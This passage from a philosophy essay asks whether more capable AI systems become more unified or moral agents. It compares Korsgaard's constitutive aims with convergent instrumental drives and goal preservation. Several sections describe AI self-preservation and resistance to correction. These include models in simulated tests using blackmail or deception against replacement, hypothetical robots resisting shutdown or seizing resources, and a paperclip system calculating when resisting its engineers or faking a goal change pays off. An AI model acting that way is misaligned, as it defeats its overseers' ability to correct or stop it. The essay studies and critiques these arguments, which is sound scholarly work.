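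Korsgaard faces the most difficulty, because her argument for morality requires agents to aim at complete unity, not just partial unity. The house example offers the start of an answer. Houses are for shelter, so a builder has a reason to fix every leak he finds, even if the structure would count as a house without the repair. Similarly, if the purpose of action is to unify the agent, then perhaps every division in an agent is a defect she has a reason to mend, however well she manages with it.

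But a builder can sensibly stop short of a perfect house. A hunter's cabin can be draughty and still be good enough for a week in the autumn. Korsgaard could reply that an agent has to live in herself all the time and can't predict what will happen to her. The prudent Maya keeps her promises as long as honesty benefits her, and she will lose her unity on the day it doesn't. If she wants to be able to act whatever happens, she needs a principle that will hold in every circumstance. This is the most promising reply, and it gives Maya a reason to want more unity than she needs this week, but no reason to want complete unity. People insure their houses against fire but not against meteorites, and Maya might likewise be content with a principle that would keep her unified in any life she is likely to lead. The reply is even weaker against the tyrannical Maya, whose obsession would keep her unified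 in almost any circumstances.

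## Whether more capable agents are more fully bound

Korsgaard allows that an action can unify its agent to a greater or lesser degree, so some agents are more fully agents than others. This suggests an optimistic argument about very capable agents, including artificial ones:

1. Agency comes in degrees.
2. How fully something is an agent depends on how closely it meets the constitutive standard of action.
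3. More capable systems are more fully agents.
4. So more capable systems come closer to meeting the constitutive standard.

If the standard were the moral law, as Korsgaard thinks it is, a system would become more moral as it became more capable, and anything clever enough to do enormous harm would be unlikely to do it. But the argument works only if "agent" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3, and people measure agency in several ways.

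### Efficacy, unity and reflection

Many philosophers of AI accept that agency comes in degrees, but they measure it along several dimensions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie 2026) describes some of these accounts. Leonard Dung lists goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel profile each system by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, because different combinations call for different kinds of oversight. Autonomy here usually means working without human direction, rather than giving oneself a law.

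Enactivists, who think agency depends on the way living things maintain themselves, would object at an earlier step in the argument. Some of them conclude that current language models aren't agents. If they are right, a more capable language model need not be any closer to being an agent.

For constitutivism, three scales matter most:

- **Efficacy** is how reliably something reaches its goals, and in how wide a range of circumstances.
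- **Unity** is how far its choices come from it as a whole and fit together over time.
- **Reflection** is how far it can step back from its ends and reject them.

Five invented cases show how these come apart.

| | Efficacy | Unity | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High, for one goal in one room | Nothing in it could conflict | None |
| Dog | Good at getting food and attention | High, since it seldom has mixed feelings about dinner | Little or none |
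| Addict who hates his craving | High when he needs the drug | Low | High |
| Corporation | High | Depends on how it makes decisions | Some, if its board can change its purpose |
| Coding agent | High on programming tasks | Varies from one run to the next | It can write about its goals, perhaps without any effect on them |

The addict may need much ingenuity to find heroin every day without money, and he has probably thought harder than most people about how he lives. But he lacks unity, because his craving defeats his judgement. Giving him a car would help him get heroin more efficiently without making him more unified.

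A further question is whether a corporation acts at all. As Fourie explains, Peter French argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules combine its members' acts into a single corporate decision, much as Canada's constitution lets its foreign minister speak for Canada. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members, and that the corporation only carries out their intentions. If French is right, a tobacco company could become more unified by improving its procedures without asking whether it should sell cigarettes.

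When people call an AI system more capable, they usually mean that it has more efficacy. Step 3 is then nearly true by definition, but it implies nothing about unity or reflection, which Korsgaard's argument for the moral law requires.

### Being subject to a standard and living up to it

The phrase "more fully bound" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a standard applies to someone with more force, or that she conforms to it more closely. Greater capability may make someone more answerable to a standard without making him conform to it any better. An accountant is answerable for false statements about money in a way that a four-year-old isn't, because he understands what he is saying and what depends on it, but he is also able to commit frauds that a four-year-old couldn't.

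Even the claim about force needs an argument, because the aim of checkmate binds a beginner at chess as much as a grandmaster, who is only better at achieving it.

Federica Berdini's work on Korsgaard helps to explain why the two senses are easy to confuse. Constitutive norms have what she calls a double nature, since they both describe agents and prescribe what agents ought to do. In *Agency's Constitutive Normativity*, she argues that this double nature is in tension with Korsgaard's view of authorship, on which an action is a person's own only if her psychology has the right organisation. For example, if the norm of unity describes what agents are like, the addict's lack of unity makes him less of an agent and his actions less his own. If the norm prescribes what agents ought to do, he is an agent we can criticise for falling short of it, but the further he falls short, the less he is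 an agent who can be criticised.

The degree argument has a problem on either reading of the norm. If the norm describes agents, so that being more fully an agent just is conforming more closely, then step 2 is true by definition. But step 3 then amounts to the claim that more capable systems conform more closely, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. If the norm is instead about what agents ought to do, then something can be fully an agent and still violate it, so step 2 is false.

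Berdini (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*, argues from disorders of agency that Korsgaard's norms seem neither necessary nor sufficient to account for agency. She still defends a thoroughly scalar view, on which agency comes in degrees, but she also holds that agency depends on social norms distinct from those of practical reasoning, and she resists treating the norms of agency as moral norms. On a view like this, an AI system might become more of an agent by taking part in practices in which others hold it to account, but getting better at programming wouldn't be enough.

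### A system with only one goal

An extremely capable version of Bostrom's sand-counting system would design sensors, hire divers, buy up Boracay's beaches and plan decades ahead. Korsgaard could describe it as an exceptionally unified agent or as a tyrant, an agent ruled by a single obsession.

One argument for calling the sand counter unified is that it has no other desires for its aim to overrule, so the aim can't be a tyrant. The tyrannical Maya, by contrast, presumably still wants friends and sleep, and her ambition overrules these desires. The sand counter also settles every choice by one general principle, and its reasons today will still have force for it tomorrow because it will want the same thing. If unity means that an agent's choices fit together, the sand counter is more unified than almost any human being.

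Korsgaard can reply that an absence of conflict isn't enough. On her Constitutional Model, an action comes from the whole agent only if the agent could have used reason to reject the desire behind it. The sand counter can use reason to reject a bad method of counting, but not to reject counting itself.

This reply may prove too much. A human tyrant has a capacity for reflection that his obsession has overridden, but the sand counter never had one. Korsgaard might have to class it with nonhuman animals, and the categorical imperative would then not bind it, however capable it became.

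Suppose its designers add the ability to reflect. The system asks whether counting sand is worth doing, concludes that it would count less sand if it stopped caring, and keeps the goal. Korsgaard can object that the system used the goal to evaluate the goal itself, but a good person would use her love of justice in the same way. As with Fred the serial killer, Korsgaard needs a way to distinguish the two cases, and she has to fall back on her argument that reflection leads any agent to value humanity. That argument is even harder to make to the sand counter than to Maya, because the sand counter has no friendships or other commitments to start from.

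The system seems unified if unity means consistency, but not if unity requires the power to refuse an end. More capability doesn't help with either, because a better sand counter is no more able to refuse its goal, and it was already consistent. It would also do well by Velleman's standard, since its behaviour is very easy to understand. If it can approve of anything, it would do well by Katsafanas's standard of stable approval too, since it has only one final motive to learn about. On Velleman's and Katsafanas's theories, then, the conclusion of the degree argument could be true without making the people who live on Boracay any safer.

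### Whether AI systems become more coherent

Real systems are less single-minded than this, and researchers have begun to test whether language models become more coherent as they grow more capable. Their experiments don't measure Korsgaard's unity directly, but a system presumably lacks some unity if its preferences contradict one another or its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. A "preference" in this research is only a disposition to choose one thing over another.

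In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles became much rarer as models became more capable, and in the largest models the chance of finding one fell below 1%. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

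These models only had to state their preferences, whereas Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, cycles were again rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

Part of this trend comes from weak models that tend to pick an option by its position. Without the six models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, and a second, rank-based measure was no longer statistically significant. A similar exclusion left no significant trend for a set of professional tasks. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because choosing by position is also incoherent. That is fair, but the trend may then show mainly that weak models fail to choose between the options, not that capable models keep becoming more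 unified.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a stricter test. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier list, used a language model to write better and worse versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. For example, a model that prefers a modest medical advance to a new park should also prefer a greater advance to the same park. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these series kept the right order throughout. When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so they could tell which versions were better. A single small dip counts as a failure, though, and most series rose overall.

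Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% with reasoning turned on, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3%. Reasoning before answering made more difference. It raised the scores of three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, though it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Korsgaard might welcome the gains, since she thinks people unify themselves by reflecting, but the models were considering which option to choose, not whether to give up an end.

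Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, appear to contradict the finding that coherence grows with capability. They gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is bias. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, the error is variance. They define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

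error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The score runs from 0, when all of a model's errors are consistent, to 1, when none are. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This held even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

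Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise with size on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

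Critics question whether this measure has much to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model with very little variance and even less bias, which would almost never go wrong yet would count as highly incoherent. A rock, or a broken model that always gave the same answer, would count as coherent. A commenter on the post who appears to be an author of the paper agrees that some of the writing overstates what the results imply for alignment. The paper itself notes that its tasks had well-specified goals, and it raises the concern that bias would dominate if people trained a capable system towards the wrong goal.

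The two sets of findings are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues ask whether a model's stated preferences are consistent with one another, while Hägele and colleagues ask whether it makes the same mistakes repeatedly. A surgeon can have clear priorities and still make unpredictable slips at the end of a long operation.

Clear priorities may also have no influence on what a system does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, and these rankings predicted about 94% of the models' other choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of language models judged the entries without seeing these promises. Entries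 written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better work, because entries written with a plea for effort added to the instructions won 76.8% of the time. Perhaps the models gave little weight to an imaginary sponsor. Still, if Maya's stated priorities never affected how hard she practised, we would doubt that she was acting on them.

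Longer tasks test whether a system stays unified over time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, discusses a test called Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it goes into a "meltdown" and rarely recovers. A capable model's average profit would indicate high efficacy without revealing these failures of unity.

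*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent agents kept to this goal under pressure, but often drifted from it when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. The paper adds that agents that resist drift could be more dangerous, because they may also resist correction. An agent that kept its goal in all circumstances would have more of the unity over time that Korsgaard asks for, but it would also be harder to stop if the goal were bad.

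## Constitutive aims compared with convergent instrumental drives

A machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay might resist being switched off even if it doesn't value its own survival, because staying on is a means to counting. The same would be true if it were calculating the digits of pi or looking for a cure for malaria. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and guard their goals against change.

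He calls these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom, who developed the argument in 2012, thinks the word is misleading. Filing a tax return helps people achieve many of their goals by keeping them out of trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Katsafanas uses "drive" in the sense that Bostrom wants to avoid. Maya's drive to make music outlasts any particular piece, whereas the sand counter would switch itself off at once if that got more sand counted.

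Omohundro's drives are supposed to be nearly universal and constitutive aims completely universal, but the two differ in where they come from and in what follows from them.

### Why so many goals need the same means

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and nothing in its goal counts against hurting them. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. A better search method, once discovered, would help it in every later game. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist, because valuing checkers would lead it to play less chess.

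Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He counts better technology among these values. Even a modest goal can lead an agent to want many resources. For example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use extra resources to check the count. It could keep checking as long as doing so had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

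Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of cases but not all, and he describes several exceptions. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. An agent that arrives after its rivals have secured all the resources may find nothing left to acquire.

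### One outcome against two

A small model shows why keeping options open helps with most goals. A robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, someone will switch it off for good. If it goes right, it can choose between a kitchen and a garden. We know nothing about its goals, so we assign each of the three outcomes an independent random value between 0 and 1. The robot heads for the outcome with the highest value.

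Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, and two of the three are on the right, so the robot goes right two times in three. It needs no wish to survive. In one case out of three, being off is what it values most, and it goes left. More generally, if there are *m* outcomes on the left and *n* on the right, the probability that it goes right is

n / (m + n)

With one outcome on the left and 99 on the right, it goes right 99 times in a hundred.

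The result depends on the robot being able to choose between the kitchen and the garden. If a coin toss decided instead, the path on the right would be worth the average of the two, and the robot would go left as often as right. The result also depends on the two values being independent. If the robot had to value the kitchen and the garden equally, they would count as one outcome, and it would again have no tendency to go right.

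*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves more general results for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among states and collects a reward in each. It defines power as, roughly, how well an agent can expect to do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have. If rewards are drawn like the values in the model, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2 at each step, while an agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

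The rewards don't have to be drawn independently. Suppose every option the agent has on the left has a counterpart on the right, so that relabelling some of the states would turn one into the other. Then swapping the rewards between counterparts turns any assignment that favours going left into one that favours going right. Across all such swaps, at least as many assignments favour right as left. Being switched off is usually a single state with no way out, so most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding it.

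*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends these results from agents that always choose perfectly to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) doesn't assume that agents collect rewards over time, and lets them rank final outcomes in any way. He concludes that there is at least some truth to the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that it may not help us predict much. We often can't say which of two options, such as a boat and a laboratory, gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants, because they make different things possible. Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

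### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophic risk from AI needs a much stronger claim than the one these theorems support. He distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization.** Some things would help agents to achieve a wide range of final goals.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
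- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So an agent can find something very useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Although most people pursue money to some extent, very few seek control over humanity. Constitutivists face a similar problem, since an agent that needs some unity or self-understanding may not want as much of it as possible.

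Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that power in their sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. A system whose goal is to save the whales, for example, also has a reason to stay switched on.

He also doubts that we can learn much by counting states. Suppose designers replace the switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of states where an agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a counterpart of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most assignments of rewards favour going there. If we trust this prediction, we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if we think a clever agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, we can't infer much from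 the fact that being switched off is only one state.

A defender of the theorems could accept the second option and count only outcomes that differ in ways agents care about. This would deal with Dreamland, but it requires assuming something about what agents care about, and the theorems were appealing partly because they seemed to need so few such assumptions.

Thorstad's last objection is that AI systems don't acquire their goals at random in training. He himself values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped these values, he would rob her. If we also added blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values would favour some crime, but that wouldn't make it any more likely that he could have turned out to be a criminal. The objection seems right, and it limits what we can learn from the model of the fork. The figure of two in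 three reflects our ignorance of the robot's goals, and we should revise it when we learn how the robot was trained.

Thorstad expects training to go fairly well, because language models understand moral instructions. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies and gave them harmless objectives. Some used blackmail or deception when something threatened their goals or they faced replacement. This is some evidence for Goal Pursuit in real systems, though it falls far short of Catastrophic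 Goal Pursuit.

### Two ways of being universal

Omohundro's drive toward self-understanding looks very much like Velleman's constitutive aim. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on his paper, Omohundro argues that almost every powerful system will want to understand itself in detail, because a careless change to its own code could spoil everything it did afterwards. But the chess robot wants to understand itself only to keep winning, and it would lose this reason if it couldn't alter itself. Velleman, by contrast, thinks that nothing could act at all without the aim of understanding itself.

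The unity Korsgaard requires of agents also has a counterpart among the instrumental drives. Omohundro describes someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. She will waste time driving in circles, so she has a reason to make her preferences consistent. Bostrom gives such arguments less weight. He says that an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but may have little to gain by correcting them if it doesn't expect to meet one. Korsgaard, by contrast, thinks disunity makes someone less of an agent even when it does them no practical harm.

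| | Constitutive aim | Convergent instrumental drive |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the necessity | The concept of action: nothing counts as acting without the aim | Means to ends: without it, the agent is less likely to achieve its final goal |
| Exceptions | None, since a single exception refutes the claim | Many, depending on the agent's goal and situation |
| Final or instrumental | Not merely a means, though it may shape how the agent pursues its other ends | Instrumental: the agent has no use for it once it stops helping |
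| What failing to have it shows | That the thing isn't acting | That the agent has an unusual goal or situation, or reasons badly about means |
| Whether it gives reasons | Yes, to every agent, if Success or some substitute for it is true | Only if the agent has a reason to pursue its final goal |

Constitutivists who rely on Success, the premise that aims give reasons, should be uneasy about the last row. The premise also applies to final goals, so it implies that the chess robot has some reason to win games and therefore some reason to rob a bank.

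### Easy money and hard games

Katsafanas uses "power" to mean overcoming resistance, and aiming at it can favour the opposite choice from seeking the kind of power that writers on AI worry about. Suppose a chess grandmaster must choose between two tournaments on the same weekend. One is for beginners and has a large cash prize, which she is certain to win. The other has no prize, and several of the players are as good as she is. The drive to acquire resources favours the beginners' tournament, since money helps with almost any goal, while Katsafanas's aim favours the harder one.

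Even if she cared only about resistance, she might play the beginners to win money for travel to harder tournaments later. But suppose she already has all the money she needs for chess. The prize would still be useful for other things, so a drive to acquire resources would still give her a reason to play the beginners, but her interest in resistance would not.

An agent's attitude to rivals also depends on which kind of power it seeks. If the chess robot could get control of every computer on Earth by pressing a button, it would have a strong reason to press it. An agent that sought resistance for its own sake would have a reason to hesitate, because it would then have less left to overcome. Turner and colleagues define power as the kind the robot seeks. Huddleston's omnipotent being would be extremely powerful on their definition but has no power in Katsafanas's sense. So evidence that AI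 systems gather resources wouldn't support Katsafanas's theory, and his theory, even if true, gives us no reason to expect them to do so.

### Gewirth's step from needs to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from something close to instrumental convergence. His argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) is about what any agent must accept from its own point of view, if it is not to contradict itself. It runs roughly as follows:

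1. I act for a purpose, so I regard the purpose as good, at least good enough to pursue.
2. I can't successfully pursue purposes without freedom and well-being.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to take them away.
5. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
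6. So I must accept that every other agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth's resulting Principle of Generic Consistency requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own.

The first three steps closely resemble the argument for a drive to survive. "Well-being" here covers life, health and the other general conditions of successful action, and the sand counter's equivalents include a power supply and working sensors. But Gewirth is looking for conditions that every agent needs, not ones that help with most goals. Even a robot whose only purpose is to switch itself off has to be free and working until it reaches the switch. His conclusion is also more modest in one way, because that robot needs these conditions for only a minute, whereas Bostrom's agents may have reason to keep acquiring resources indefinitely.

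This part of the argument needs little more than the instrumental principle, so anyone who acts will find it hard to reject. Most critics attack the fourth step. A chess player needs her king to keep playing and does all she can to protect it, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. The sand counter could likewise defend its power supply without believing that anyone has a duty to keep it running. Bernard Williams made a similar objection, that an agent can want others not to interfere without telling them that they ought not to. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that people can claim rights only where social rules already confer them. He compared claiming a right elsewhere to presenting a cheque in a society without money.

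Gewirth answers that an agent who doesn't claim the right has to accept that others are permitted to take away its freedom and well-being, even though it has just said it must have them. This answer assumes that the agent must have some view about what others are permitted to do. But the sand counter can predict what people will do and take precautions without judging whether they are permitted to do it.

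Even if Gewirth could establish the fourth step, Korsgaard's egoist could still deny that other agents' claims give her any reason to act.

A 2026 proposal applies Gewirth's principle to Anthropic's blackmail tests. It treats the models' behaviour as "ostensible agency", meaning that it is purposive and sensitive to context, whether or not the models have full moral standing. Following Deryck Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson, it recommends treating something as an agent when we don't know whether it is one, unless doing so creates a greater risk of harm to another agent. If keeping an AI system running would endanger people, they may contain it or shut it down, provided no milder measure would be enough.

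This is a sensible way to reason under uncertainty about how people should treat AI systems, but it gives no reason to expect the systems to accept the principle themselves. A model that uses blackmail to avoid replacement behaves as though it valued the conditions of its own activity, but it shows no respect for its victim's freedom. Critics of the fourth step would expect this behavior from an agent that had reached the third step but not the fourth.

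### Land, Taylor and the only real ends

The British philosopher Nick Land argues in his 2013 blog post *Against Orthogonality* that Omohundro's convergent instrumental drives are the only real final ends. According to Land, every final value in nature began as an instrumental one that grew out of proportion. He also argues that a system that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete any system that uses it for something else.

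If Land were right, the sand counter's interest in sand would be superficial, and its real ends would be the same as the chess robot's. But the origin of a goal doesn't settle what someone wants now. A gourmet's love of food may exist because eating kept his ancestors alive, but if he goes on eating butter after his doctor tells him it is killing him, survival is not his only real end.

Competition doesn't show that survival and growth are the only real ends either. An agent that wants to count sand could spend centuries improving itself before it starts counting, so its goal need not make it fall behind. If competition never let up, the agent might never count anything, and agents like it might die out. Even then, Land would have shown which agents last, not what something must aim at in order to act.

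In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees with Land that intelligence and goals are not fully independent, but denies that all goals converge as intelligence increases. One reason for the dependence, she argues, is that an agent that learns more may come to describe the world in different terms, and goals it formed in the old terms may have to change. Someone who has devoted her life to pleasing the gods, for example, will need another purpose if she stops believing in them. But losing that belief doesn't determine what her new purpose should be, and if two people lose the same faith, one may take up medicine and the other poker.

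## Keeping one's identity and keeping one's goals

Suppose Hannah, who teaches Sunday school and has raised two children in her church, begins to doubt its teachings. She could have two different reasons for resisting her doubts. If her faith is a practical identity in Korsgaard's sense, a description under which she values herself, then losing it would feel like losing herself. She also wants to bring people to God, and she may foresee that she would stop doing so if she lost her faith.

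An agent's worry about what would happen after its goals changed doesn't require a sense of self, so it could apply to any system that pursues a goal. Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for the resulting tendency to prevent changes to one's present final goals.

### A thousand paperclips or ten

Suppose a system's only final goal is to make paperclips, and its engineers want to change that goal to making thumbtacks. The system expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 10 if it accepts the new one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain that the system needs some criterion for comparing the two goals, and that before the change it has only its present goal to use. It therefore keeps that goal, because doing so leads to more paperclips. It might make a million thumbtacks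 with the new goal, but its present goal gives thumbtacks no value.

The calculation assumes that the system cares about future outcomes. In a forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler 2025), one commenter describes a system that counts only the paperclips its next action will produce. If two actions would each produce ten paperclips, but one would also make the system want cakes, it has no reason to prefer either. A system that counts the paperclips it will make over its whole lifetime will avoid the action that would make it want cakes.

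The system also has to foresee the change. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the argument that an agent fixated on maximising a score would never choose to alter how it scores outcomes. The argument covers only agents intelligent enough to predict that an action would have this effect. A system that doesn't realise a software update will change its scoring will expect 1,000 paperclips whether or not it accepts the update.

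Resistance may also reduce the number of paperclips the system makes. If it reduces the total by *c*, it is worthwhile only when 1,000 − *c* > 10, so the system should accept any loss below 990. Or suppose that resistance works with probability *p*, and that the engineers will scrap the system if it fails. Then resistance is worthwhile when 1,000*p* > 10, so a chance just over 1% is enough. But if the system would still make 900 paperclips with its new goal, it would need a chance of more than 90%.

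A system with several goals may have less reason to resist its engineers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation, which has to serve an agent's goals as a whole. If the paperclip system also had the goal of doing what its engineers asked, resisting them would help with one goal at the expense of the other.

Most importantly, the system has to judge the future by its present goal. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of the world on successive days, and let V₀ measure how good a state is by the goal the system has now. The paperclip system tries to maximise the total

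V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

A different system might judge each day by whatever goal it will have on that day:

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

Another comment in the discussion points out that such a system would want to give itself very easy goals as soon as it could. For example, it might make itself want only that the sun rise.

A system might also discover that it can raise the paperclip count in its own memory without making any paperclips. Miller and colleagues say that if it does this, we were wrong about its goal, which must have been the number in its memory all along. That may be right in some cases, but if we say this whenever a system seems to abandon its goal, no system could count as having abandoned one.

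### Leaving a church

Hannah's son marries a man, and her church tells her to break off contact with her son. She spends a year reading, praying and arguing with her husband, then decides that no church should ask this of her and leaves the church.

Hannah has lost a practical identity, but she is still a unified agent. On Korsgaard's account, people can reject an identity on reflection, and Hannah does so from her standpoint as a mother and as someone who learned in the church to care about honesty. She can explain her decision in terms she would have understood a year earlier.

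If she had reasoned like the paperclip maximizer, she would not have spent the year reading. At the start, her goal was to bring people to God as her church taught, and the books might make her useless for that. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* uses the same reasoning to explain why a superintelligent machine might be able to reconsider its goal and still have no motive to change it. The machine might even reach correct conclusions about morality, but it would have no reason to act on them if they didn't help it make paperclips.

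Dung considers the objection that people often revise their final goals. He replies that we might identify people's final goals with basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. He also suggests that training may fix an AI system's goals independently of its reasoning, which may not be true of humans. The suggestion about training seems better to me. Hannah's faith was never a means to food or oxygen, so a theory that counts only biological drives as final goals leaves out most of what she has lived for.

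A defender of the goal-based explanation could say that Hannah's final goal never changed. Perhaps she always wanted to love her family well, and had thought the church would help her do it. This is possible, but the way she lost her faith also matters. If someone had slipped a drug into her tea that destroyed her faith overnight, she would have ended up in the same place, outside the church and on good terms with her son. If she cared only about outcomes, she should mind the drug no more than the year of reading. Most people would mind it far more, and Korsgaard can explain this by the fact that, with the drug, Hannah wouldn't have decided anything.

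Valuing an identity for its own sake can also lead someone to keep it when it no longer achieves anything. Hannah might go on thinking of herself as a Sunday school teacher after the last pupil had left. The paperclip system has no such attachment to its goal. It would have no reason to give up even one paperclip to protect that goal if another factory were certain to make the 1,000 paperclips whether or not the system kept it.

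### When changing a goal serves it

Since goal preservation is only a means, it should have exceptions. Omohundro described three cases in which an agent might change its goals: when it has preferences about their form, when they take up a lot of storage, and when the change would improve how other agents treat it.

Miller and colleagues develop the last of these. Suppose the system promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Once she has helped, the system would lose by rewarding her and gain nothing, so Alice expects it to break its promise and doesn't help. If the system could visibly change its goals so that breaking a promise counted heavily against an outcome, she would trust it and both would do better.

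Suppose the engineers distrust the system and will probably switch it off, so that it expects to make only 10 paperclips if it keeps its goal as it is. If it comes to give equal weight to what the engineers want, and they can check that it has, it expects to make 400. Judged by its present goal, it should accept the change, by the same reasoning that led it to refuse the thumbtacks.

According to Miller and colleagues, most such cases will meet three conditions:

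- the agent expects the change to serve its old goal;
- it cares how other agents will treat it;
- those agents can observe its goals, at least in part.

An agent with no serious rivals would therefore have little reason to change, but one that expects enemies might change in strange ways. For example, a paperclip system could adopt a hatred of green paperclips and let its enemies find out. They would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the number of paperclips.

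A series of sensible changes can still end badly. In another of their examples, a system that wants paperclips and a system that wants thumbtacks form an alliance. To make it binding, each changes its goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The allies agree because they calculate that the extra thumbtacks will make up for the lost paperclips. The paperclip system now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it accepted both changes voluntarily and each served the goals it had at the time.

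The system could have guarded against this by adding a rule, when it first changed its goal, against any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But an ally that wanted thumbtacks would have less reason to trust a partner that still used its old goal to block changes. The system would also do better, by its old goal, if it only pretended to change, so other agents will look for hard-to-fake evidence that the change is real.

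Miller and colleagues think that if many evenly matched systems competed for scarce resources and failed to coordinate, they might each give up almost everything they originally wanted in order to win over the others. A politician who adopts whatever conviction will gain her the next ally is in a similar position. Each change may serve the aims she has at the time, but after thirty years she may have none of the aims she started with. Korsgaard would say that she has failed to keep herself unified as an agent. On the goal-based explanation, we can criticise her only if her present aims give her reason for regret.

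### Whether reason forbids dropping a goal

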